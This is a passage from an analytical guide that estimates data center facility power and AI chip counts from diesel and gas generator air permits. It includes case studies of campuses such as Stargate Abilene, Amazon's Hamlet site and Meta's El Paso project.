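Across the whole country, however, diesel capacity overstates how much power data centers use. *Diesel Generators at Data Centers*, a report by the policy group Better Data Center Project, estimates that US data centers had 55 GW of diesel generators in 2024 and used about 200 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. That is an average draw of about 23 GW, so nameplate capacity was 2.4 times average load. The ratio was nearly the same in 2018, at 2.3, when data centers had 20 GW of generators and used 76 TWh.

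Spares and headroom explain only part of the gap. Owners also size generators for peak demand, which may come on a hot afternoon when cooling uses the most power, whereas 23 GW is a year-round average. Some halls are also partly empty because customers install their servers gradually.

Capacity totals based on permits also include generators for buildings that don't exist yet. JLARC, the Virginia legislature's research agency, found that a data center building usually takes 12 to 18 months to construct, and the generators can arrive late in that period. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* showed a building at Anthropic's Lake Mariner site in New York with a finished shell and no generators beside it.

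The national totals can't separate these effects, but plausible values easily multiply to 2.4. For example:

1.2 (spares) × 1.1 (headroom) × 1.3 (peak over average load) × 1.4 (empty and unbuilt space) = 2.4

Estimating facility power from generator capacity requires correcting only for spares and headroom, which together give a factor of 1.32. For a campus with 250 MW of generators, dividing by 1.32 gives a facility power of 189 MW. Dividing by 2.4 gives 104 MW, which is a guess at the campus's current average power draw. Using that figure as facility power would nearly halve the estimated size of the campus.

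Virginia has a much higher ratio, with 27 GW of permitted generators by the end of 2025. Sierra Club's *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs*, a survey of the state's permits, found that the average data center has around 20 generators and that two dozen campuses have more than 100.

Virginia's data centers drew roughly 4 GW on average in 2023. US data centers used 176 TWh that year, according to a national laboratory estimate cited by the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, and Han and colleagues put Virginia's share at about 20 percent, or 35 TWh. The permitted generators' total capacity is almost seven times the average load.

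Part of the gap comes from comparing permits in 2025 with electricity use in 2023. But Virginia's data centers would have to average about 11 GW, nearly three times their 2023 load, for the ratio to fall to 2.4. It seems more likely that many of the generators are for buildings that are unfinished or half empty. Virginia's 27 GW is also about half of the national total for 2024, although the state used only a fifth of the electricity, so the two totals may count different things. Blue Virginia's count for Northern Virginia, which may be older, is much smaller, at over 4,000 generators with 11 GW. Using that count would lower the ratio to 2.7.

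An accident in July 2024 gives a more direct measurement. A voltage fluctuation in Northern Virginia caused 60 data centers to disconnect from the grid simultaneously, leaving a 1,500 MW surplus on the grid, the Belfer Center reports. That is an average of 25 MW per data center, half the roughly 50 MW of generators at the Sierra Club's average site. The 60 sites may not have been typical, and some may have dropped only part of their load, but this ratio of two is much closer to the national ratio than to seven.

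Permits can overstate today's load and still understate what data centers plan to use. According to the Virginia Conservation Network (2026), the Virginia utility Dominion Energy has 51 GW of contracted capacity with data centers, and supplying it all would probably take decades. The generators permitted so far could carry only about half of that, even if none of them were spares.

### AI campuses with too little backup

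The national ratio doesn't give a useful estimate for a campus like Lighthouse, which Vantage is building for OpenAI and Oracle in Port Washington, Wisconsin. The air permit applications list 45 diesel generators with a combined output of 87 MW, according to the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *Port Washington Data Center Proposal*. But Vantage Data Centers (2025) announced four data centers there with close to a gigawatt of AI capacity, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* projects 902 MW of IT power by the end of 2028.

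With a peak PUE of 1.4, the campus would need about 1,260 MW, close to the 1.3 GW that Clean Wisconsin's table gives for the first phase. The 45 diesel generators could supply 7 percent of that, so using their capacity to estimate peak load would give a figure too low by a factor of 14. Vantage could still apply for more, but it would need about 650 generators of the same average size to back up the whole campus. The 45 probably back up cooling pumps, network equipment and other systems that have to stay on, rather than the AI chips.

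An AI company might accept this partly because training can be interrupted. A training run regularly saves its progress in files called checkpoints, so after a power cut the company loses the work done since the last checkpoint and the time needed to restart. Cloud customers are less tolerant of interruptions. Amazon told Inside Climate News that its data centers have backup generators to ensure uninterrupted service for hospitals, schools and emergency services (*Inside the Secretive Deal for a $10 Billion Data Center*).

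A reliable grid connection also makes backup less valuable. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a Fairwater site in Atlanta chosen partly for its dependable utility power. Microsoft says the site can achieve 99.99 percent availability, which allows about 53 minutes without power a year. The company therefore installed neither onsite generation for the AI chips nor the uninterruptible power supplies that normally keep servers running until generators start. An air permit for such a site might list a few small diesels for other equipment, or none.

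Batteries can cover short interruptions and keep a training run powered long enough to save a checkpoint. They burn no fuel, so they don't appear in an air permit's list of engines.

Gas turbines can replace diesels too. Goodnight's 519 MW of backup diesels could power only about half of the campus, but a 933 MW gas plant is also planned there. Turbines can fail, however, so an owner who depends entirely on gas may still want a full set of diesels. In July 2026, a data center in Virginia with no grid connection lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and had to run on diesel, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

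Pollution limits can make full backup impractical. Port Washington is in an area that fails the federal ozone standard, and Clean Wisconsin (2026) says the draft permit limits fuel use to 324,000 gallons a year to keep NOx below 50 tons. A large diesel generator produces roughly 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon, so the 45 machines could run at full output for about 52 hours a year. Levens (2026), in *Critics fume over diesel generator health concerns at AI data center*, reports that they could emit 2,407 pounds of NOx an hour, according to an analysis for an environmental law center. At the same rate per megawatt, generators backing up the whole campus would emit over 17 tons an hour and reach a 50-ton limit in about three hours. SCR would remove roughly 90 percent of the NOx, but Vantage's plans don't include it.

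Comparing generator capacity with floor area can help show whether a data center has only partial backup. The Microsoft data center that was already under construction in 2024 has 1.1 million square feet, according to Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Data Center to Use Renewable Diesel*, and its 39 core generators provide about 106 watts per square foot. Amazon's campus in Hamlet, North Carolina, will have 21 buildings of 200,000 square feet each and 1,600 MW of diesel generation, or 381 watts per square foot, according to its application as reported in WHQR's *Public hearing planned for Amazon and Duke Energy data center project* (2026). Microsoft designed Fairwater to pack in chips as densely as possible, so if it had full backup, its generator capacity per square foot should be at least as high as Amazon's.

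When the diesel generators look too small for the buildings, their working capacity is better treated as a minimum for the finished campus's power demand. Cooling equipment, substations and utility filings are then better evidence of the full load.

### Adding up split permits

The Hamlet campus also has two sets of diesel engines, each under its own permit. North Carolina's environmental agency announced the final permits in August (NC DEQ, *NCDEQ's Division of Air Quality requires additional monitoring, testing*, 2026). They allow Amazon to operate 588 emergency engines and Duke Energy, the local utility, to operate 57 more as bridge power, for a total of 645. Before the final permits, Rives and Bennett (2026) reported a total of 649 for S&P Global, less than 1 percent higher, because they counted 592 engines for Amazon. Inside Climate News also counted 592 for Amazon, based on the draft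 permit.

Someone who searched only for Amazon's name could easily miss Duke's engines. NC DEQ's *Public Hearing* (2026), the official notice, lists Amazon's application under Energy Way Tech Campus and Duke's under "Richmond County Turbines", at a different address. Duke already had a gas power plant across the road, and the state treated the new diesel engines as part of that plant even though they would stand on Amazon's land.

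Environmental groups argued that the state should count all the engines as one source. Amazon's draft permit allowed 249.9 tons of NOx a year and Duke's allowed 39.9 tons for the bridge engines, so the total of 289.8 tons would have exceeded the 250-ton threshold for a PSD permit. The dispute was about whether the two sets of engines were under common control. According to the North Carolina League of Conservation Voters' *Technical Comments Opposing Amazon's and Duke Energy's Draft Permits* (2026), Duke had told the state that the bridge engines would serve only Amazon, which would pay their entire cost. The state replied that Duke would control the bridge engines and that the two sets had different purposes, and it kept the permits separate.

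A reader needs both permits to estimate the size of the campus but shouldn't simply add their megawatts. The League's rough total for the two is 1.7 GW, which suggests that Duke's engines add about 100 MW to Amazon's 1,600 MW. However, Duke must retire its engines within a year of starting them, while Amazon's will remain as backup. According to NC DEQ's *DEQ announces joint public hearing on Amazon data center* (2026), the two sets will not normally run together, apart from limited overlap during testing and startup.

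It is better to start from Amazon's 1,600 MW alone, or about 76 MW per building. The assumptions used for Microsoft then give a central estimate of about 1,300 MW of facility power, with a range of 720 to 1,600 MW. The whole range assumes that Amazon bought enough generators to carry its full load. This is more plausible here than at Port Washington because the diesel capacity per square foot is high.

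Adding generator capacity across permits is correct when the permits cover permanent backup for different buildings on the same campus. In its *Air Permit to Construct Application* for a facility in Frederick County, Maryland, Amazon states that the facility is a separate source from its BWI-150 data center campus. An estimate of Amazon's total capacity across both should include the generators in both files.

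Duke's permit still helps estimate how much of the Hamlet campus will run in its first year. The draft limited the 57 engines to 6.06 million gallons of diesel, enough to generate about 85,000 MWh, or an average of only 10 MW over a year. At 100 MW, the engines would use up the allowance in about five weeks, so Duke can't be planning to power more than a small part of the campus before the grid connection is ready.

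## Estimating campus power from onsite gas turbines and engines

A gas plant beside a data center may be the campus's only source of electricity, or it may start only when the grid fails. Its nameplate capacity can therefore be far above or far below the campus's facility power. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene has 360 MW of gas turbines but probably needs about 1,200 MW. Another Stargate campus 20 kilometers away is due to have 2,580 MW of gas engines for a load of roughly 2,000 MW.

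Estimating a campus's power from an air permit requires working out what the onsite plant is for, subtracting the capacity of spare machines and the capacity lost in hot weather, and then adding the power that the grid can reliably supply.

### What the plant is for

| Role | Evidence to look for | What the plant's capacity shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sole supply | "Islanded" or "off-grid" in the application, year-round hours, no substation | A ceiling on the load |
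| Bridge power | Trailer-mounted machines, an end date, a substation under construction | A ceiling on the load until the grid connection opens |
| Supplement to the grid | A working grid connection and year-round hours | The part of the load that the grid doesn't cover |
| Backup | A low cap on hours, a grid connection big enough for the whole campus | The part of the load that the owner wants to protect |

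Permitted hours are the easiest of these clues to misread. Turbines and engines permitted to run all year may still be backup, because an owner may ask for more hours than it expects to need.

A plant can also look like a permanent power supply when it is only meant to run until the campus connects to the grid. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Cleanview's survey of data centers that generate their own power, Thomas describes an off-grid gas plant that Williams, an energy company, is building for Meta in Bowling Green, Ohio, under a ten-year agreement. Satellite images show that the site is within a few hundred feet of a large substation, and Meta has told local officials that it will pay for new substations and transmission lines. Thomas concludes that the campus will eventually connect to the grid.

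The Bowling Green plant will also have 339 MW of batteries, because the power demand of AI training can rise and fall faster than gas turbines and engines can adjust. Batteries store electricity but don't generate any, so counting them along with the 350 MW of gas generation would nearly double the plant's apparent size.

### Machine types and ratings

Most onsite plants use many small machines, partly because the largest and most efficient turbines have waiting lists that run into the 2030s. The ratings below come mostly from Thomas. The heat rates are the averages that *The Power Behind AI* used to estimate emissions in an Environmental Integrity Project report by Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues.

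| Type | Examples | Rating per machine (MW) | Average heat rate (Btu/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer-mounted aeroderivative turbine | GE Vernova TM2500 | 35 | 10,688 |
| Larger simple-cycle turbine | Solar Titan 350, GE Vernova LM6000, ProEnergy PE6000 | 38 to 50 | 10,688 |
| Combined-cycle plant | Gas turbines with a steam turbine | 200 to over 600 per plant or unit | 7,614 |
| Reciprocating engine | Generac, Caterpillar, Jenbacher | 0.45 to 4.5 | 9,025 |

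An aeroderivative turbine is an aircraft engine adapted to drive a generator. GE says it can install a TM2500 in 14 days, which makes the model popular for bridge power. Solar's smaller Titan 130, rated at 16.5 MW, also comes in a mobile version.

Reciprocating engines have pistons, like a car engine, and a large campus needs hundreds of them. A company called Misae applied for 206 gas generators with a total capacity of 519 MW at a data center near San Antonio, according to Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026). Each is about 2.5 MW, the size of a typical backup diesel, so a reader has to check the fuel and the permitted hours to tell whether engines of this size are for backup.

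Steam power is easy to miscount in combined-cycle plants. Fermi America bought three used GE turbines that generate a total of 135 MW on their own, or over 200 MW once the company adds equipment to make steam from their exhaust. It also bought six Siemens SGT-800 turbines that it rates at 478 MW, or about 80 MW each. One SGT-800 generates only about 50 to 60 MW alone, so the 478 MW almost certainly includes steam power.

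The average heat rates are a fallback for permit files that give heat input but no model. For the 620 MW Siemens units discussed earlier, the combined-cycle average gives an estimate of only 494 MW.

Knowing the machine type also improves estimates based on greenhouse gas emissions. The earlier estimate of about 2 GW for the Westline campus in Texas used an emission factor for simple-cycle turbines. Bird and colleagues' factor for engines, 0.49 US tons per MWh, raises the estimate to 2.26 GW. The true figure is 2.409 GW, according to Oil and Gas Watch's *Company plans massive gas power plant for data center* (2026), so the error falls from 17 percent to 6 percent.

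### Hot weather and spare machines

Manufacturers usually rate gas turbines at 15°C (59°F) and sea level. Hot or high-altitude air is thinner, so less of it passes through the turbine and the output falls. As a rule of thumb, a turbine loses about 0.7 percent of its output for each degree Celsius above 15 and about 3.5 percent for each 300 meters of altitude.

Abilene is roughly 540 meters above sea level, and summer afternoons there can reach 38°C. Under those conditions, a turbine rated at 34.1 MW would be expected to produce about 27 MW, or 21 percent less. Cooling the incoming air can recover much of the lost output. Reciprocating engines usually lose less. Some applications list output at several temperatures, and these figures are better than any rule of thumb. The figure for the hottest case is the most relevant because the campus's load peaks on the same afternoons.

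An off-grid campus also needs spare machines, since it can't fall back on the grid when a turbine breaks down or needs maintenance. One way to estimate how many is to compare the nameplate capacity of off-grid plants with the power they are supposed to deliver.

| Plant | Nameplate capacity (MW) | Intended supply (MW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, New Albany, Ohio (each of two plants) | 307 | 200 | 65% |
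| Meta, Bowling Green, Ohio | 514 | 350 | 68% |
| Nebius fuel cells, undisclosed US site | 328 | 250 | 76% |
| Stargate Frontier, Texas | 2,582 | 1,960 | 76% |

The nameplate figures for the Meta plants come from Bird and colleagues' inventory, and the intended supply figures come from Thomas. Nebius, which rents out AI computing, has a contract that guarantees about 250 MW from 328 MW of fuel cells.

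The Frontier figure is less direct. Cleanview describes an entirely off-grid campus with 1.4 GW of IT capacity, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* also projects 1,400 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, this IT capacity implies 1,960 MW of facility power. At a PUE of 1.2, the ratio would be 65 percent.

These few cases suggest that an off-grid plant can reliably supply roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of its nameplate capacity. Some of the remaining capacity might come from machines meant for later phases rather than spares, so the ratio is only a starting point.

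### Bounds on facility power

The plant's firm output is what it can supply on a hot day with its spares idle:

firm onsite output = (machines − spares) × expected local output per machine

For an off-grid campus, the plant sets a ceiling:

facility power ≤ firm onsite output

An owner willing to run without spares could power a somewhat larger campus, up to the combined expected local output of all the machines. If the number of spares and the local losses are unknown, 65 to 76 percent of nameplate capacity is a reasonable estimate of campus power. Westline's 2,409 MW plant would supply only its own data center, so the campus probably needs no more than 1.6 to 1.8 GW.

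There is no equally good lower bound, because an owner can build far more generation than the first buildings need, as Crusoe may be doing at Goodnight.

A grid-connected campus has two sources, and the bounds depend on how much they overlap:

larger of (firm onsite output, firm grid supply) ≤ facility power ≤ firm onsite output + firm grid supply

The upper bound applies if the campus needs the onsite plant and the grid at the same time, and the lower bound applies if either could power the whole campus and the other is for backup. Both bounds assume that the campus is finished and that its owner hasn't bought far more onsite or grid capacity than the campus needs and doesn't sell power to others.

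Firm grid supply is the power that the utility has committed to provide even when demand is high. It isn't in the air permit, so the reader has to find it in utility filings or company statements, or infer it from the size of the substation. Even firm supply can be interrupted. A Texas law passed in June 2025 lets the grid operator disconnect loads above 75 MW when the grid is under stress, which gives a Texas campus a reason to keep turbines even if its grid connection is large enough to power the whole site.

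### Stargate Abilene

TCEQ's draft operating permit for Crusoe's Abilene campus lists each turbine and generator but not the turbines' ratings. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR)* for a later change to the GE turbines' fuel gives their rating, and Thomas gives the rating for the Titans.

| Machines already built | Number | Rating (MW) | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 350 gas turbines | 5 | 38 | 190 |
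| GE LM2500 gas turbines | 5 | 34.1 | 170.5 |
| Emergency diesel generators | 62 | 2 to 3 | 169.9 |

The turbines have a total nameplate capacity of 360.5 MW. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists the same total, under the plant's name in the permit file. The firm output is about 260 MW if we apply the rule of thumb for Abilene's heat and altitude and keep one Titan as a spare.

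The permits allow the turbines to run continuously, but Crusoe told Floodlight that they will only be for backup. Their emission limits let the turbines and diesels emit more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, or about 4,400 tons per megawatt of turbines. A turbine running 200 hours a year would emit only about 100 tons per megawatt. Crusoe evidently wanted permission to use the turbines for daily power, but the limits don't show whether it planned to.

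Under a later application, each of the five GE turbines could burn diesel for up to 200 hours a year and natural gas the rest of the time, which would keep them available if the gas supply failed. The draft operating permit also lists a 40,000-barrel diesel tank, separate from the 62 small tanks that match the 62 generators. If the large tank is for the GE turbines, it could run all five at full output for more than five days. Storing that much fuel suggests that the owner cares about backup, but a plant that supplies daily power might need it too.

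The dates slightly support Crusoe's account. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, the first 200 MW of the campus was operating in September 2025, but Crusoe did not finish the turbines until January 2026, so the first phase must have relied on the grid or on a partly finished plant. Crusoe also says the campus draws mainly on the Texas grid. Cleanview thinks the turbines may still serve as bridge power for training until the full grid connection is ready, then switch to backup.

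Floodlight's thermal image, taken in late March 2026, shows one of the ten turbines running. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, only two of the eight buildings were operational, with about 300 MW of facility power. Supplying them entirely from turbines would take eight or nine at full output. If only one was running, it was probably a test or a small supplement to the grid. But Floodlight doesn't report whether the other nine were idle, and a single image can't show how the plant runs for the rest of the year.

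Epoch AI has six estimates of Abilene's facility power, based on cooling equipment, chips and direct reports of capacity. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy, which gives 1,176 MW for all eight buildings.

| Figure used as facility power | MW | Share of Epoch AI's chosen estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 62 diesel generators | 170 | 14% |
| 10 gas turbines | 360 | 31% |
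| Turbines and diesels together | 530 | 45% |
| Epoch AI's lowest estimate, eight buildings | 1,112 | 95% |
| Epoch AI's highest estimate, eight buildings | 1,520 | 129% |

Assuming that the turbines were the only power supply would lead to an estimate of less than a third of the campus's likely size. In April 2026, however, the turbines' capacity exceeded the campus's entire operational load. Their share fell as more buildings opened, with no change needed to the permit.

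The estimate still needs a figure for the grid supply. Floodlight found promotional materials from May 2025 in which the developers said they had contracts to secure 1.2 GW by the end of that year. If all of that is firm grid supply, the bounds for the finished campus are 1,200 and 1,460 MW. If the 1.2 GW includes the turbines, the grid supplies only about 840 MW and the bounds are 840 and 1,100 MW.

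Epoch AI's 1,176 MW is close to the bottom of the first range and a little above the top of the second. This fits a grid connection sized for the whole campus, with the turbines as backup. But it is weak evidence, because some of Epoch AI's six estimates use reported power capacity and may repeat the developers' own figure.

In November 2025, Crusoe applied for 41 more turbines and 18 more diesel generators. Global Energy Monitor lists the new turbines at 1,398 MW in total, or 34.1 MW each. Its tracker also lists 190.9 MW for the new diesel generators, or 10.6 MW each, which is several times the usual size. Subtracting the 169.9 MW already at the site leaves exactly 21 MW, so the figure may include the old generators by mistake.

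The expansion turbines look more like daily supply. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR)* for this application describes the equipment as for "onsite consumption in data center buildings". The expected greenhouse gas emissions are about 4,500 tons per megawatt, which again implies that the turbines would run for most of the year. But the rate is almost the same for the ten turbines that Crusoe calls backup, so the tonnage can't prove whether these turbines are daily supply or backup either.

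The expansion may also have a different user. OpenAI cancelled its plans to expand at Abilene in March 2026 and Microsoft later took the capacity, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. All 51 turbines total 1,759 MW, but attributing that to OpenAI would probably include Microsoft's power. If Microsoft's buildings get all their power from the 41 turbines, the off-grid ratio gives an estimated load of 0.9 to 1.1 GW.

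Crusoe may not buy them all. It has ordered 29 GE turbines of this type and installed five at Abilene. Even if it sends the other 24 there, they would cover only 818 MW of the expansion. The application also lists a second model, so the remaining capacity could come from another supplier.

### Meta's El Paso campus

Meta's El Paso project has a simpler equipment list. Enchanted Rock, a company that builds small power systems, plans to install 813 gas engines of 450 kilowatts each:

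813 × 0.45 MW = 366 MW

Thomas thinks the engines are almost certainly ERT500s. Inferring from the name that each engine produces 500 kilowatts would give a total of 407 MW, which is 11 percent too high.

Meta has said the campus could grow to 1 GW. The engines could power little more than a third of that even if they all ran at once. If a tenth were spares, the rest could supply about 330 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.2, this would leave about 275 MW for computing.

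For the first five years, the engines will run off-grid and serve only Meta. During that time, 330 MW is a reasonable ceiling for the part of the campus that depends on them, but it excludes buildings with another supply. After that, the local utility, El Paso Electric, will probably seek approval to connect the engines to its system. The utility could then count them among the plants that supply the campus through the grid, in which case adding their 366 MW to Meta's grid supply would count the same power twice.

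Bird and colleagues expect the 366 MW of engines to start in the second quarter of 2027, and 1 GW is a possible final size, so neither figure is a good estimate of what the campus uses today.

### National inventories of gas plants

Several groups have already collected these files, and their inventories help readers find the name on a project's permit. Bird and colleagues, for example, list Meta's El Paso plant as the McCloud Generation Facility. Their list also links to the available public records and gives each plant's capacity and emissions.

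Bird and colleagues found 74 planned gas plants for data centers, with a total capacity of 143 GW. They counted plants of at least 100 MW that would supply a data center directly and were not yet complete on April 30, 2026. Thirty-two of the 74 are in Texas.

Most of this capacity is far from producing electricity. Developers had not applied for an air permit for 43 projects. There were also 15 pending applications, four draft permits and 24 final permits. The counts add up to more than 74 because some plants need several permits. Only four of the projects with final permits were under construction.

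Cleanview's data, as Thomas reports it, covers 59 data centers and also includes plants already running. In mid-2026 their status was:

| Status of the power plant | Projects | Capacity (GW) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 | 2% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 | 1% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 | 37% |
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 | 60% |

Thomas also mentions about 7.8 GW at projects "under construction" that could come online in 2027, but that figure includes any plant where work has started anywhere on the campus. At Frontier, five data center buildings were going up, but satellite images showed no generating equipment for the planned 2.58 GW. The 1.1 GW figure is therefore better for estimating near-term power. Thomas forecasts 5 GW of operating capacity at the end of 2027 if many projects are late, and 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant is on time.

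A permit is only modest evidence that a plant will be built. Route Fifty reports that TCEQ approved Misae's 519 MW plant about three weeks after the application. Bird and colleagues don't expect the plant to operate until the second quarter of 2028.

Even carefully compiled inventories can give different capacities for the same site. For Abilene, Bird and colleagues list only the 1,398 MW expansion, because the first turbines were already finished. Global Energy Monitor lists both the expansion and the first turbines, for a total of 1,759 MW. Cleanview gives about 1.2 GW, based largely on the turbines that Crusoe has ordered. For Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus in New Mexico, Bird and colleagues list two gas plants totaling 4,069 MW. Thomas gives 2.45 GW, because the developers announced in late April 2026 that they would use fuel cells instead of turbines.

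For plants without a permit application, Bird and colleagues calculated the emissions in their inventory from the announced megawatts, so converting those tons back into megawatts only recovers the announcement. Two 5,000 MW projects, for example, have the same greenhouse gas total, 29,015,083 tons a year. An independent check has to start from a permit file, and more than half of the planned plants didn't have one yet.

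## Converting megawatts into a number of AI chips

Three divisions turn a figure for facility power into a number of chips:

IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE

server power = IT power ÷ 1.14

number of chips = server power ÷ server power per chip

The first two remove the electricity that never reaches an AI server. The third depends on the type of chip. Air permits don't normally name the chip, so the reader has to infer it from the data center's owner and opening date.

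### From the site to its servers

Peak PUE, the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity, is usually 1.2 for hyperscalers (large cloud and internet companies) and 1.4 for other owners. Epoch AI got the 1.4 by averaging two published figures, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute for data centers above 30 MW and 1.35 from SemiAnalysis for sites with Nvidia chips. Air cooling tends to raise the ratio because it is less efficient than evaporative cooling.

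Companies usually publish ordinary PUE, which is calculated from a whole year's electricity use. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. That is too low for this calculation, because the site needs enough capacity for the hottest days.

The starting figure also has to be capacity rather than consumption. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, so a campus that averages 210 MW could easily have a capacity of 300 MW.

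In an example from Nvidia, a 100 MW site loses 20 MW to facility overhead, which implies a PUE of 1.25. Nvidia then subtracts 10 MW for losses in the racks and 10 MW for failures, restarts and checkpoints, which leaves 60 MW for useful AI work. A chip count should be based on the 80 MW left after facility overhead, because a server's power rating should already include the losses inside it, and failures, restarts and checkpoints don't change the number of chips installed.

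The factor of 1.14 allows for IT equipment outside the AI servers, such as network switches and management computers. Epoch AI took it from Nvidia's reference design for GB200 servers and applies it to every type of chip, so it is less certain for Google's and Amazon's own hardware.

### A chip's rating and its share of the server

A chip's data sheet gives its thermal design power, which is roughly the most power the chip alone can draw for a sustained period. For an H100, this is 0.7 kilowatts. Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications* gives a peak of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. The extra power goes to processors, memory, networking and fans. Dividing IT power by 0.7 kilowatts instead of 1.275 would raise the estimated number of H100s by about 80%.

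The ratio of server power to chip power, called the server overhead, is 1.82 for this H100 server and 1.53 for the GB200. When Epoch AI lacks better data, it uses a combined factor of 1.74 (1.53 × 1.14). Applying that factor to H100s would overstate their number by about 19 percent, so it's better to use the specifications of the actual server.

The GB200 NVL72 is a rack with 72 Blackwell AI chips (GPUs). Eight racks need 1.2 MW, including networking, storage and management computers, according to Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*. That is 2.08 kW of IT power per GPU, and dividing by 1.14 leaves 1.83 kW for the server. Other sources give slightly different figures. Nvidia's *Hardware* gives about 120 kW per rack, or 1.67 kW per GPU, while a SpaceX filing cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) implies 1.91 kW per GPU.

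The name "GB200" can cause a larger error. Strictly, a GB200 is a "superchip" with two GPUs, so the rack holds 36 GB200s. But Epoch AI finds that people in the industry who refer to 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 GPUs, so counting them as superchips would double the number of GPUs.

These factors can be checked against Abilene. Crusoe disclosed that each building has 50,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and 103 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). Dividing 103 MW by 1.14 and then by 1.83 kilowatts gives 49,400 GPUs, about 1 percent below the disclosed number. But Crusoe may have planned the building from the same Nvidia specifications, so the match doesn't show how much power the servers actually use.

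### The same 300 MW with three kinds of chip

Counting chips is a poor way to compare campuses, because a new chip can do several times as much work as an old one. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases it on the peak number of 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic that AI companies now use widely:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 quadrillion

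The figure must be the "dense" one. Nvidia often advertises a "sparse" figure, which is twice as high because it assumes a shortcut that most AI work can't use. For the GB200 rack, Nvidia's *DGX GB200* lists 720 quadrillion operations per second sparse and 360 quadrillion dense, or 5 quadrillion dense per GPU. The 17.5 quadrillion that Nvidia lists for its newer Rubin GPU is already dense, so it shouldn't be halved.

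Suppose a permit and other evidence suggest a facility power of 300 MW, and the owner isn't a hyperscaler. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 214 MW of IT power, and dividing that by 1.14 leaves 188 MW for AI servers.

| Chip | Chip's own rating (kW) | Server power per chip (kW) | Number of chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.7 | 1.275 | 147,000 | 1 | 147,000 |
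| GB200 | 1.2 | 1.83 | 103,000 | 2.53 | 260,000 |
| Rubin | 2.3 | 3.15 | 59,600 | 8.84 | 527,000 |

The Rubin campus and the H100 campus could have identical air permits, even though the Rubin campus has 60 percent fewer chips and 3.6 times the computing capacity. For a hyperscaler, a peak PUE of 1.2 would raise every total by 17 percent.

The Rubin row is the least certain. Its server power is based on Nvidia's figure of 227 kilowatts for a 72-GPU rack at the highest power setting. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives the chip's rating as 2.3 kilowatts, up from 1.8. Multiplying the 2.3-kilowatt rating by Epoch AI's general factor of 1.74 gives 4.0 kilowatts of IT power per chip instead of 3.6, which would lower the total to about 472,000 H100e.

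An owner might also fit in many more chips. Racks rarely all need their maximum power at the same moment, and Nvidia sells a design called MaxLPS that lets them share the available power. According to Nvidia's specifications, a 100 MW site built this way holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs. At that density, 300 MW would hold 120,000, twice the number in the table. More efficient cooling explains some of the difference, but the table's method gives only 69,600 even with a peak PUE of 1.2.

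Nvidia's figure is a design target, and the software that shares the power is still a developer preview. Nvidia also says that training leaves less power to share than inference (running finished models for users). For a Rubin campus that opened in 2026, 59,600 chips is a more cautious estimate, while 120,000 is closer to what a later inference site might reach.

The choice of 8-bit arithmetic also matters more for Rubin. Epoch AI says the number format usually makes little difference when comparing chips, but Rubin performs only 4 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, about four times as many as an H100. By that 16-bit measure, the 59,600 Rubin GPUs would equal about 241,000 H100s, rather than the 527,000 calculated with 8-bit arithmetic. Both figures are based on theoretical peak performance, and real workloads can fall well short of it.

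### Inferring the chip generation

The likely chip type depends on when the building opens, which may be years after the owner applies for the air permit. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into service about one quarter after their sale, so it looks at what the owner was buying about a quarter before the opening. For a Microsoft data center operating by the second quarter of 2025, this suggests Nvidia B200s, the GPUs in a GB200. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it suggests a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, TPUv6e and TPUv7.

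In this method, "owner" means the company that owns the chips, which may not be named in the permit file. At Abilene, Crusoe applied for the permits, but Oracle owns the chips. Oracle buys mostly from Nvidia, so given the date, the chips are probably Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) shows how much the date matters. The campus is due to have five buildings, each with an estimated 79 MW of IT power.

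| Building | Opening | H100e added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 |

The fifth building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first with the same power. The last two figures are much less certain than the others, because Google had not started either building as of May 2026 and the estimates depend on how efficient its future chips are.

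A site's owner can affect its computing capacity per megawatt as much as its date does. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). Abilene has 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100e. Amazon's site uses the company's own Trainium2 chips, so it has 20 percent less computing capacity than Abilene despite having 26 percent more power.

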